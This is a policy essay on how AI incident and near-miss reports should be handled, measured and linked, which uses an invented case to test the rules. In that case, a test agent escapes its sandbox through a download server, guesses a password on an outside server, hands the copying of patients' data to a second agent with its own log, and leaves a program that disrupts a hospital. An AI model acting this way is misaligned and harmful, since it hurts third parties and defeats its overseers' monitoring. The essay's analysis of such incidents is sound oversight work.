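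Naming the company can cause problems even when the harm is serious. First accounts may be wrong, and an accusation can do a company lasting damage even if an investigation later rejects it. OpenAI and outside researchers still disagree about what OpenAI's agents did to RubyGems. A published narrative can also expose victims' private information or an unrepaired flaw. A company that expects to be named also has more reason to argue that an event falls below the threshold.

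An authority can reduce most of these drawbacks by confirming the basic facts first, publishing the company's reply and withholding technical details until the repair is complete. It can do less about disputes over the threshold.

California and New York instead anonymize everything in their annual reports, including deaths. This is probably too protective for deaths and injuries, but about right for cases where a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone. If the office treated the two separately, it would also no longer need to disguise the rarest events. In the illustrative table, it could publish the five harmful events as named accounts and the seven deceptions as a single yearly total.

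Some near misses will become public with names attached, whatever the custodian does. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a driverless car that missed a turn and tried to pull over on a highway. The entry names both the passenger and Tesla. A custodian that received a report of the same event could not make the event anonymous, but it could decline to confirm that it had received a report.

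## Taking one incident through both channels

The following example is invented. It is set in March 2027, when New York's law will be in force, and assumes that new legislation has created a near-miss channel run by a safety institute with no power to punish anyone. The legislation protects reports to that channel and the analysis in them, but not logs or other original records.

A developer in California is testing how well an AI agent repairs faulty software. The developer already sells the agent's underlying model in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The test environment has no internet access except through a server for downloading software packages. The agent discovers that this server also forwards other traffic, and uses it to log in to a machine at a software company that carries laboratory results to hospitals in the United States and Europe.

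### Day 1: an agent reaches another company's server

On Monday morning an engineer sees a monitoring alert and stops the test. The agent's log shows that it guessed a default password, looked through some folders and logged out. Nothing seems to be missing or broken.

The head of the test team must immediately decide whether to call the software company. Calling matters more than any report, because only the company can check its server, and it doesn't yet know that it should. Someone else, whom the developer should have named long before, decides whether to report the event and to whom. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to have criteria and severity scores ready for such decisions, and to rehearse reporting as well as containment. But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two developers could score the same event differently.

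No reporting deadline starts, because as far as anyone knows, none of the harms in the EU's definition has occurred. California and New York don't require a report either, since nobody has been hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. A short mandatory list that included break-ins at other organizations would already require a report, but no such list exists. On day 2 the engineer reports the event to the near-miss channel, with the developer's approval.

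Under the federal guidance, this is a control incident and not a near miss, because the agent got past its operator's controls. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that the guidance's definition lacks. An engineer who had read only the press release could reasonably call the login a near miss. The custodian should therefore ask the engineer what the agent did and choose the label, rather than leave that choice to the engineer.

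Nobody knows yet whether the agent took anything, or whether an outsider told it to log in. An outsider could have done so through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The guidance classes actions that follow such instructions as "instructed", so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. If that happened here, the developer was itself attacked, and its report would need more about the attacker, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends for security incidents. To find out, investigators need everything the agent read before it logged in.

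The developer must also decide when to restart the test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that, under the guidance, executives should take part personally in such decisions once they know the risks. An executive who approved a restart on day 3 would be relying on the agent's log alone, which is a good reason to wait for the software company's findings.

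### Day 6: the agent copied customer data

On Saturday the software company's investigators report that somebody copied a file with contact details and test results for about 30,000 people. The developer finds the file in its own test environment. The engineer missed it on Monday because the agent had handed the copying to a second agent, which kept a separate log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends tracking how agents delegate work so that investigators can find where a breach began.

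An executive now makes the decision, with legal advice, because the event may have become a serious incident under EU law. Copying people's test results probably breaches data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right, and the Code allows 15 days to report that. But this also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the Code allows only five days.

The five-day deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's part in the incident. If the copying counts as the incident, the deadline is day 11. If the login does, the deadline is today, because the developer has known about it since Monday.

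The developer should file a report that weekend. It could argue that a cybersecurity breach is not a listed harm, or that the interference with rights was too small to count, but winning either argument would gain it little, since the Code accepts an incomplete first report. California and New York still require no report, because copying data injures nobody. Privacy laws set separate deadlines for notifying the people whose data is in the file.

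### Day 12: a hospital service was interrupted

On the second Friday, a hospital in Rotterdam traces an earlier outage to the same server. The agent had left a program running that slowly filled the disk, and on the night of day 2 the hospital received no electronic laboratory results for nine hours. Staff phoned the laboratory instead. The hospital doesn't know whether a late result harmed a patient, and expects to spend several weeks finding out.

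The executive has to decide whether the outage triggers another reporting deadline. The service came back, so the EU's two-day limit for irreversible disruptions probably does not apply. The developer has already filed a report, so it can add the outage to that report the same day instead of waiting for its next four-weekly update.

Neither state requires a report unless the outage injured someone. California's 24-hour rule for imminent risks doesn't change this, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after it has killed or injured someone. Read literally, the rule would not have applied even if the developer had known about the outage at two in the morning, while doctors were waiting for urgent results.

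| What the developer knows | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the agent logged in | No clock | No clock | No clock |
| Day 6: it copied customer data | Probably five days, ending on day 11 or arguably on day 6; otherwise 15 days, ending on day 21 | No clock | No clock |
| Day 12: a hospital lost a service for nine hours | Probably no new clock; day 14 if the disruption counts as irreversible | No clock | No clock |
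| Day 30, if the hospital finds that the outage seriously injured a patient | 15 days for the new harm, ending on day 45 | 15 days, ending on day 45; 24 hours if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | 72 hours, ending on day 33 |

The American states could therefore hear about this event a month after it happened, or never.

### What the reports contain

CSET recommends that reports cover the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the context. It designed the list for mandatory reports but also offers it as a template for voluntary ones. A developer could therefore use the same headings in both channels, but would fill them in differently.

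| Heading | Near-miss report, day 2 | First report to the AI Office, day 7 | Update, day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Agent left its test environment and logged in to an outside server | Adds the copying of data | Adds the interrupted service |
| Harm and severity | None known | Exposure of about 30,000 people's data | Nine hours without electronic results; effect on patients unknown |
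| Technical data | Model, tools and permissions; the fault in the download server | Adds the second agent's log | Adds the program that filled the disk |
| Those affected | The software company | Adds the people in the file | Adds the hospital and its patients |
| Context | Why the team thought the environment was sealed, and who had doubted it | What the test was for and how the developer responded | How hospital staff coped |

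The two channels differ most in the context they receive. On day 2 the engineer tells the custodian that a colleague had questioned the download server's settings in January and that nobody followed up. The developer's lawyers are unlikely to volunteer this to the AI Office on day 7, though an honest root-cause analysis would have to include it later.

The European Commission's draft template is for high-risk systems, and this agent isn't one, so the developer would follow the Code's list of contents instead. If California later required a report, a few sentences would be enough.

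*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends describing an agent's behavior as a sequence of steps, because an agent combines tools and data while it runs, and the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed in development. The paper also warns that clocks on different machines can disagree. If the developer's log shows the agent leaving at 2:10 and the software company's shows 2:14, someone has to work out whether the clocks differ or the agent did something else for four minutes.

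Outsiders discovered both harms in this example, and the developer's first report to the custodian mentioned neither. To address this problem, CSET proposes an independent agency that would look for facts that are not apparent when a company reports.

### Moving a near miss into the mandatory channel

By day 6 the custodian has a confidential report about an event that the developer probably has to report to the AI Office. A legislature should set the rules for this situation before anyone files a report, because reporters need to know what they are agreeing to.

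Under the simplest rule, the developer writes the mandatory report from its original records, and the near-miss report stays with the custodian. This keeps the promise of confidentiality, and the regulator gets the facts from the company accountable for them. But the rule depends on the developer noticing that the event has become reportable and being honest about it. It also fails if an engineer told only the custodian and the developer doesn't know about the event.

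A law could instead require the custodian to alert the regulator whenever a near miss turns out to have caused serious harm. The regulator would depend less on the developer's honesty, but the custodian would have to apply three jurisdictions' definitions to incomplete facts. The custodian also couldn't report harms it hadn't heard about, so on day 6 the developer would have a good reason not to tell it about the copied file.

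The effect on day 2 could be even worse, because a cautious lawyer would tell the engineer to wait until it was clear that nothing serious had happened, and the custodian would lose the days when a warning was most useful. If the custodian had followed NASA's practice and already removed the developer's identity, an alert might also come too late to name the developer.

A custodian that may only urge the company to report keeps reporters' trust more easily. Urging would help if the company had misread the law, but would do little if it had decided to stay silent.

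A combination looks best. The developer would have to file a new report with the regulator, and a custodian that thought an event had become reportable would have to send the developer a dated notice explaining why. From that date, the law would treat the developer as aware of the facts in the notice. The near-miss report would stay protected if the developer then filed on time, but lose protection if it ignored the notice. To enforce this, the regulator would need the right to request the notice once it had opened a case on other evidence. The custodian would also have to keep names for perhaps 60 days, which is longer than NASA does.

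The custodian would itself go to the regulator only if the danger was continuing, under an exception it had announced in advance. In this example the outage ended on day 3, so the exception would not apply. It would apply if the program were still filling disks at other hospitals and the developer had done nothing about it.

If an engineer filed without the employer's knowledge, the notice could reveal that somebody had talked. The custodian could base the notice on the software company's account, if it had one, or ask the engineer before sending it.

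### Sorting reports and linking duplicates

When the engineer's report arrives, an analyst should decide within a day whether the danger is continuing, whether the law may already require a report, and whether other developers could have the same fault, and leave other questions for later. The custodian might have many reports to sort. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026.

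One login could easily produce half a dozen reports. By day 12 the engineer, the developer, the software company and the hospital may all have reported the same event somewhere. The software company may also have to report it to CISA under CIRCIA, the US cyber-incident statute, once CISA's rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA expected to finish the rule by September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November. A National Law Review guide to the proposed version lists health care and information technology among the sectors covered, and notes that a law firm, insurer or security company could file on the victim's behalf.

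An office that only counted reports would record one incident as several. To match the reports, it needs the same few details from everyone, such as times, network addresses and the method of entry. CISA has changed its form along these lines. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes that cut duplicate questions and help analysts set priorities. Mascellino adds that the form now includes detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

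Analysts should link the reports without merging them into a single account, because differences between the reports can be evidence. They should also be careful about who sees the links. The regulator can safely give the custodian its reference number for an event, but if the custodian sent back its own number, the regulator would learn that a confidential report existed.

Both offices should keep every dated version of an amended report. The developer honestly answered "no harm known" on day 2, but that answer was wrong by day 12. Without the earlier version, nobody could tell whether the developer had been mistaken or had lied.

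### Preserving the evidence

The developer has to preserve evidence on day 1, before it knows whether the event is serious. It should copy the whole test environment, including the agents' messages, commands and memory, the network traffic, and any alerts that staff dismissed. The software company should copy its server before repairing it. According to Hoefer, the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. But the methods are still developing, and NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among its topics for future work.

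Some good security practices can destroy evidence. The guidance recommends discarding test machines after one run where possible, so that agents can't leave notes or programs on them for later. But if the machines delete themselves when the run ends, the logs may be deleted too. Developers should therefore copy the logs elsewhere before the deletion, automatically and on every run.

An AI law could adapt a preservation rule that already applies to American defense contractors. According to DC3, the US Defense Department's cyber crime center, contractors must keep images of affected systems and recordings of network traffic for 90 days after a cyber incident, so that the department has time to request the data or decline it. Letting the authority decline is sensible because complete records of an AI test can be enormous. But a rule triggered by a report doesn't preserve evidence of an event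 that nobody has noticed. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August, so developers also need to keep ordinary logs for longer than 90 days.

### Warnings and feedback

On day 3 the custodian could warn other developers that a server meant for downloading packages may pass on other traffic, and tell them how to test for this. The warning need not mention the software company, the date or the purpose of the test. The custodian should show the engineer a draft first, because a technical mistake could send dozens of teams looking for the wrong fault.

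After day 6, the custodian could advise developers to check the logs of any agents their agents start. After day 12, it could advise them to look for programs left behind on outside machines. Under the federal guidance, developers should already be looking for ways an agent's activity could persist, but a busy team is probably more likely to check after a warning based on a real event.

The engineer should also hear back. The Institute of Medicine found that people stopped reporting partly because they got no response. A custodian that deletes names cannot write to the reporter months later, but it could give the engineer a receipt number for looking up what it had learned and whether it had sent a warning. By day 12, the engineer could use the number to see that the event had become far more serious than it looked on Monday.

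### Common failures and their signs

The easiest mistake is to leave nobody responsible for deciding whether to report. The security team assumes the lawyers will decide, while the lawyers wait for facts from the researchers. Signs of this include a long gap between the first alert and any written decision, or a first report that arrives the day after a journalist calls. The federal guidance may contribute slightly, because it lists reporting as the last of five stages, after recovery. A team that followed the stages in order could still be repairing its test environment when the EU deadline passed on day 11. The developer should name one person and a deputy, and have them record a decision within a day of each important new fact, including any decision not to report.

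Overwritten evidence is harder to spot, because a missing log looks much like a period when nothing happened. One sign is that the same answers remain "unknown" from the first report to the last. Another is a test environment created after the incident, which means somebody rebuilt it. The drills the guidance recommends could reveal the problem earlier if they included reconstructing an ordinary run from the week before.

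Developers may also file serious events as near misses, either by mistake or deliberately. The clearest sign is that a victim has reported harm to the regulator while the custodian's record of the same event still lists harm as "none known". In this example, the developer didn't know about the harm on day 2. It would look worse if the developer had updated the technical details several times but never the harm. The custodian can make misfiling harder by asking every reporter again, after a week and after a month, whether anyone was hurt or lost data and whether the reporter has checked with the organization whose system the agent entered.

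## Checking whether the regime works

Missing logs and misfiled near misses are signs of trouble in one incident, but a legislature also has to judge whether the regime as a whole works. The best-known figure is usually the number of reports, but the capture rate, the share of independently discovered incidents that somebody had already reported, is a better test. Federal inspectors have estimated the capture rate twice for American hospitals, with discouraging results. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for an official AI channel.

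### Why the number of reports misleads

If reports to a near-miss channel rise from 130 to 180 in a year, AI agents may be escaping more often, engineers may have come to trust the custodian more, developers may be searching their logs more thoroughly, or the custodian may have widened its definition of a near miss. A fall is just as ambiguous. If voluntary reports had dropped after California sued OpenAI, the drop would not have shown that agents were behaving better, because the lawsuit might have discouraged reporting.

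*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites research from other safety-critical industries that found incentives, institutional design and the availability of confidential channels significantly affected recorded incident rates.

Public databases have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database added 109 records from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, 36% more. This increase does not necessarily mean that incidents became more frequent, because the records added in a given period do not all describe events from that period (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The totals also depend on what journalists cover and how much time the editors have.

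A count of near-miss reports is most useful when it is close to zero, because a developer that runs millions of agent tests a year and reports no near misses is probably not looking for them or not disclosing the ones it finds.

### Four better measures

Measuring the capture rate requires a list of incidents from outside the reporting system. The list could come from random audits of developers' logs, or from victims, court cases, journalists and outside researchers. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wants a national AI incident database, but Bloomberg Government says companies would report to it. A list compiled from companies' reports could not show which incidents they had left out.

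The time from event to report shows whether warnings arrive while they are still useful. But a developer that searches for old incidents can have a longer median delay than one that never looks. Anthropic, for example, found a January break-in only when it searched its records again in August, which added a delay of about seven months to its figures. An authority should therefore read the median delay alongside the capture rate.

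The ratio of near misses to serious incidents roughly indicates how much warning the regime gets before harm occurs. If the true ratio is close to Wei and Heim's upper estimate of 300, a regime that receives only three near-miss reports for each serious incident is missing most near misses. The ratio is unstable, however, when there are few serious incidents. If the custodian receives 120 near-miss reports and the regulator receives two serious incident reports, the ratio is 60, and one more serious incident would cut it to 40. Developers could also inflate the ratio by filing trivial reports, so it works better as a rough check than as a target.

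The share of reports that lead to a verified fix shows whether anyone acts on them. "Verified" should mean that someone other than the developer has checked the fix, for instance by repeating the test that failed. The share should cover only reports for which an analyst asked for a fix, because many near-miss reports are useful mainly when combined with others. Someone also has to judge whether the fix addresses the cause. If a developer changes only one default password, its next agent may still be able to leave the test environment.

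### A worked capture rate

The figures in this example are invented. In its first year, a custodian receives reports of 130 distinct near misses. An auditor then examines a random sample of agent runs at every participating developer, without looking at the reports, and finds 40 events that meet the definition of a near miss. The custodian checks its files and finds that developers or their staff had reported 26 of the 40.

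The capture rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. If the custodian receives reports of 65% of all near misses, its 130 reports mean there were about 200 near misses in total (130 ÷ 0.65).

In the second year the custodian receives 180 reports, and another audit finds 40 events. The increase in reports could mean that more events occurred or that people reported a larger share of them, depending on how many of the 40 had been reported.

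| | Year 1 | Year 2, if reporting improved | Year 2, if near misses increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct near misses reported | 130 | 180 | 180 |
| Events the auditor found | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, already reported | 26 | 36 | 26 |
| Capture rate | 65% | 90% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 200 | 200 | 277 |

A sample of 40 is large enough to suggest that a rise in the capture rate from 65% to 90% is real, but it gives only a rough estimate of the total number of near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the first year's capture rate is about 50% to 78%, so the true total could be anywhere from about 170 to 260. An auditor would need to find several hundred events to detect a modest rise in danger.

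The estimate of the total also assumes that the events the auditor finds are as likely to have been reported as those the auditor misses. This is doubtful, because a dramatic escape leaves more traces in the logs and is harder for staff to ignore, so the auditor is more likely to find it and staff are more likely to report it. If so, the true capture rate is lower than 65% and the true total is higher than 200. Developers could bias the result further if they knew in advance which runs the auditor would examine.

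Even a real rise in the total can hide an improvement. If developers ran twice as many agents in the second year, a rise from 200 near misses to 277 would mean fewer near misses per agent.

Serious incidents are too rare to sample this way. An authority that expects a dozen a year should try to list every one that becomes known by any route and check whether each is in its files.

### Record reviews in American hospitals

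The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done the most useful capture studies. Its reviewers first used patients' medical records to identify harm, whether or not anyone had reported it. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each event.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a nationally representative sample of patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Every hospital reviewed had an incident reporting system, and administrators said they relied heavily on it to find problems, but the systems had captured an estimated 14% of the harm.

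The office repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harm events. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) found that the hospitals had missed about half. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that they missed 49% and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The capture rate was therefore between about 35%, if they missed all the unclear events, and 51%, if they captured them all.

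The drop in the share of patient harm events that hospitals missed, from 86% to 49%, may only partly reflect progress, because the 2012 figure covered incident reporting systems alone, while the later one also counted events captured by hospitals' other surveillance systems. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) treats the drop as progress, but HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, describes the later results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier.

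For a two-tier design, the reasons for the gaps matter more than the percentages. In the 2012 review, administrators said staff had not perceived 61% of all harm events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. So even if fear explained every event in that 25%, it would account for only about three in ten of the missing reports. Administrators may be reluctant to say their staff are afraid, but the later review found a similar pattern. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and explained them as known complications or side effects.

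An AI engineer could easily make the same mistake. If agents often try to reach a forbidden website and fail, the team may come to see the attempts as normal rather than as near misses. Legal protection would not help then, because the team wouldn't think there was anything to report. A short list of reportable events, with examples, might prompt them to report the attempts.

Hospitals also failed to pass on events they had captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 captured events and found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside authority, but hospitals had reported only five. With so few cases, the true reporting rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 58%, but even 58% would be poor for a mandatory channel. The rate for all reportable harm was probably lower, since hospitals could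 not report events they had never captured.

Few of the captured events led to an investigation, and even fewer to an improvement. HHS OIG recommended that two federal health agencies work toward common definitions of harm, and that one of them make sure hospital inspectors hold hospitals to Medicare's quality-improvement requirement. Its public recommendation tracker has listed all of the recommendations from this review as unimplemented. An AI regulator or custodian could usefully publish a similar tracker for the fixes it requests.

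These reviews show that a reporting system can exist in every hospital and still miss most of the harm, but they cannot show whether having two channels helps. The second review covered a period when federal law already protected hospitals' voluntary reports. Without that protection, reporting systems might have captured even less harm, but the review had no comparison group to test this. The reviewers looked for harm to patients, so the results don't directly measure the reporting of near misses. Hospitals were also answering questions about events from five years earlier, which may be why so many answers were unclear.

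### The midair collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Thousands of close encounters were already on record, but most of those records came from machines. The accident is therefore only partly a case of ignored near-miss reports, though people often cite it as one.

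In March 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) compares this with 944,179 commercial flights in and out, which is about one event for every 62 flights. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the time that the data came from a voluntary reporting system.

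The board's later analysis describes the data differently. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gives an average of 390 encounters a month for the same period, from an automated system that searches aircraft position data for risky situations. That comes to 15,210 over 39 months, so these are almost certainly the same events. Pilots had reported far fewer. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) acknowledges that the initial and later estimates conflicted and that "close encounter" had no standard definition.

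| Type of record | What it counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports through airline programs | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters, 2020–2024 | 18 a year |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to airline pilots to maneuver, within 10 nautical miles of the airport, 2023–2025 | 15 a month |
| Radar-based records | Airplanes and helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of each other, 2018–2025 | 5.6 a month |
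| Radar-based records | The same, within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Automated risk system | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | 390 a month |

These figures allow a crude estimate of the share of encounters that pilots reported. Eighteen reports a year is about 27% of the encounters within 500 feet, but only 0.4% of those the automated system recorded. Neither figure is a true capture rate, because nobody matched individual reports to individual encounters, pilots also reported through other systems, and many of the encounters beyond 500 feet were probably safe. But the gap between them shows that a capture rate depends heavily on the definition of a near miss, so an AI regime should settle that definition before it starts measuring.

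The reports were few, but they described many of the problems that investigators later found, including complex airspace, poor radio communication and helicopters flying above their recommended altitude. Controllers at the airport had also identified the site of the later collision as a hotspot. They first proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route after a near collision there in 2013, but the FAA did not adopt the idea. The FAA also refused to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart, saying the term referred to movements on the ground. It removed that part of the route less than two months after the accident.

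The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in its statement of the probable cause. The share of warnings that led to a fix would have revealed much more about the reporting system than the number of reports, which on its own would have suggested that the system was working.

More data would not have been enough, either. The automated system flagged 874 events near the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. Homendy found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its staff read each report only to check whether the developer had broken the law.

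The Army's experience suggests that fear may not fully explain why people stay silent. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident, yet investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in which pilots felt comfortable raising safety concerns with their officers. The pilots gave no reason for not using the reporting systems. Some may not have known how close they had come to other aircraft. If a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment set off an alarm in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot might never hear about it.

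AI developers can be in the helicopter pilot's position, as OpenAI says it was over the Hugging Face break-in. The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a close encounter, while the data still exist. Some evidence suggests this would help, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alarms. The board also wants an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. A custodian for AI could similarly notify the operators of any system an agent had entered and define near misses so that software could search logs for them.

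The accident is weak evidence about custodian separation. NASA's confidential system held some of the relevant reports, but the FAA had access to those and to much other data, so the failure did not come from keeping information from the regulator. It is also a single case, which investigators studied because it ended in disaster. Other airports may have had as many close encounters without a collision, and the accident record does not include collisions that reports helped prevent.

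### Does near-miss reporting reduce harm?

The hospital reviews measure how much reporting systems record, and the collision investigation shows what happened to some of the information, but neither tests whether a near-miss channel makes anyone safer.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two more encouraging findings about disclosure. Injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Both cases involved public disclosure that named the companies, so they support publishing serious harms with company names but provide little evidence about confidential channels.

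A convincing test of near-miss reporting would be hard to design. Comparing incident counts before and after a channel opens would fail, because the channel itself makes incidents more visible. Comparing developers that join with those that don't would also mislead, since careful developers are more likely to join. A legislature could randomly assign developers different start dates and measure harm from victims' records rather than developers' reports. But with a handful of developers and a few serious incidents a year, even a large effect might be indistinguishable from chance.

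Testing whether warnings change what developers do would be easier. For a low-risk fault, the custodian could warn half the developers a month before the other half, then have an auditor check how many in each group had fixed it by the end of that month. The custodian shouldn't delay warnings about dangerous faults to run this test. The result wouldn't show how many injuries the channel prevented, but if its warnings led to no fixes, it would be unlikely to be preventing any.

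### What is on record for AI

In the World Internet Conference's 24-country assessment, about two-thirds of countries had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring signals of risk, but only around a quarter had them for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. The second figure is little evidence about near misses, because a country could count as stable without covering them. It needed an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of an authority receiving or handling at least one AI incident. A country that ignored near misses could even get the top grade if it shared information between institutions and had responded officially to an incident in a public database.

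The comparison also measures whether arrangements exist, not how well they work. Researchers recorded "no" when they found no public evidence, so the results may understate what exists in countries that publish little. State and provincial rules could count, so California's law may have improved the United States' results.

Chincholikar and Chawla's study of securities filings comes closer to measuring a capture rate. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

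Companies specifically identified only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in their filings, and disclosed a directly related legal consequence for another three. For 278 incidents the filings contained general language about AI risk, but that language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases. The few real disclosures mostly involved money or formal legal proceedings. For example, the property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported an impact of about $478 million from its self-driving unit, Cruise.

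Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample and a different method. They examined 1,901 incidents, using AI models with human checks to classify incidents and filings. AI companies and the organizations using their systems had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the event or in its next regular filing. The gap was widest for harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for only 2% of these harms, compared with 67% of system failures. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent.

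Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure does not mean a company broke the law. Securities rules require companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and during most of the period no American law required them to report AI incidents as such. The sample also leaves out incidents that never became public, and 243 that involved private companies, presumably including OpenAI and Anthropic. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The result is best read as a baseline for how little companies officially disclose about particular AI incidents when no rule specifically requires it. If a new reporting duty works, the equivalent figure for the incidents it covers should be far higher.

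Nobody outside the authorities can yet calculate that figure. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received. California's first annual summary, due in January, may include one.

Most of the 2026 incidents became public through victims, journalists and outside researchers rather than through an official channel. OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to California's investigators, or at most a third.

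California's Office of Emergency Services could publish a first capture rate without a new law. It would list the year's publicly known incidents, decide which met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, and check how many of those the developers had reported. Because the reports are confidential, only the office or an auditor with access could make this comparison. If very few known incidents met the definition, the office could not calculate a meaningful rate, and legislators would have a strong reason to reconsider the threshold.
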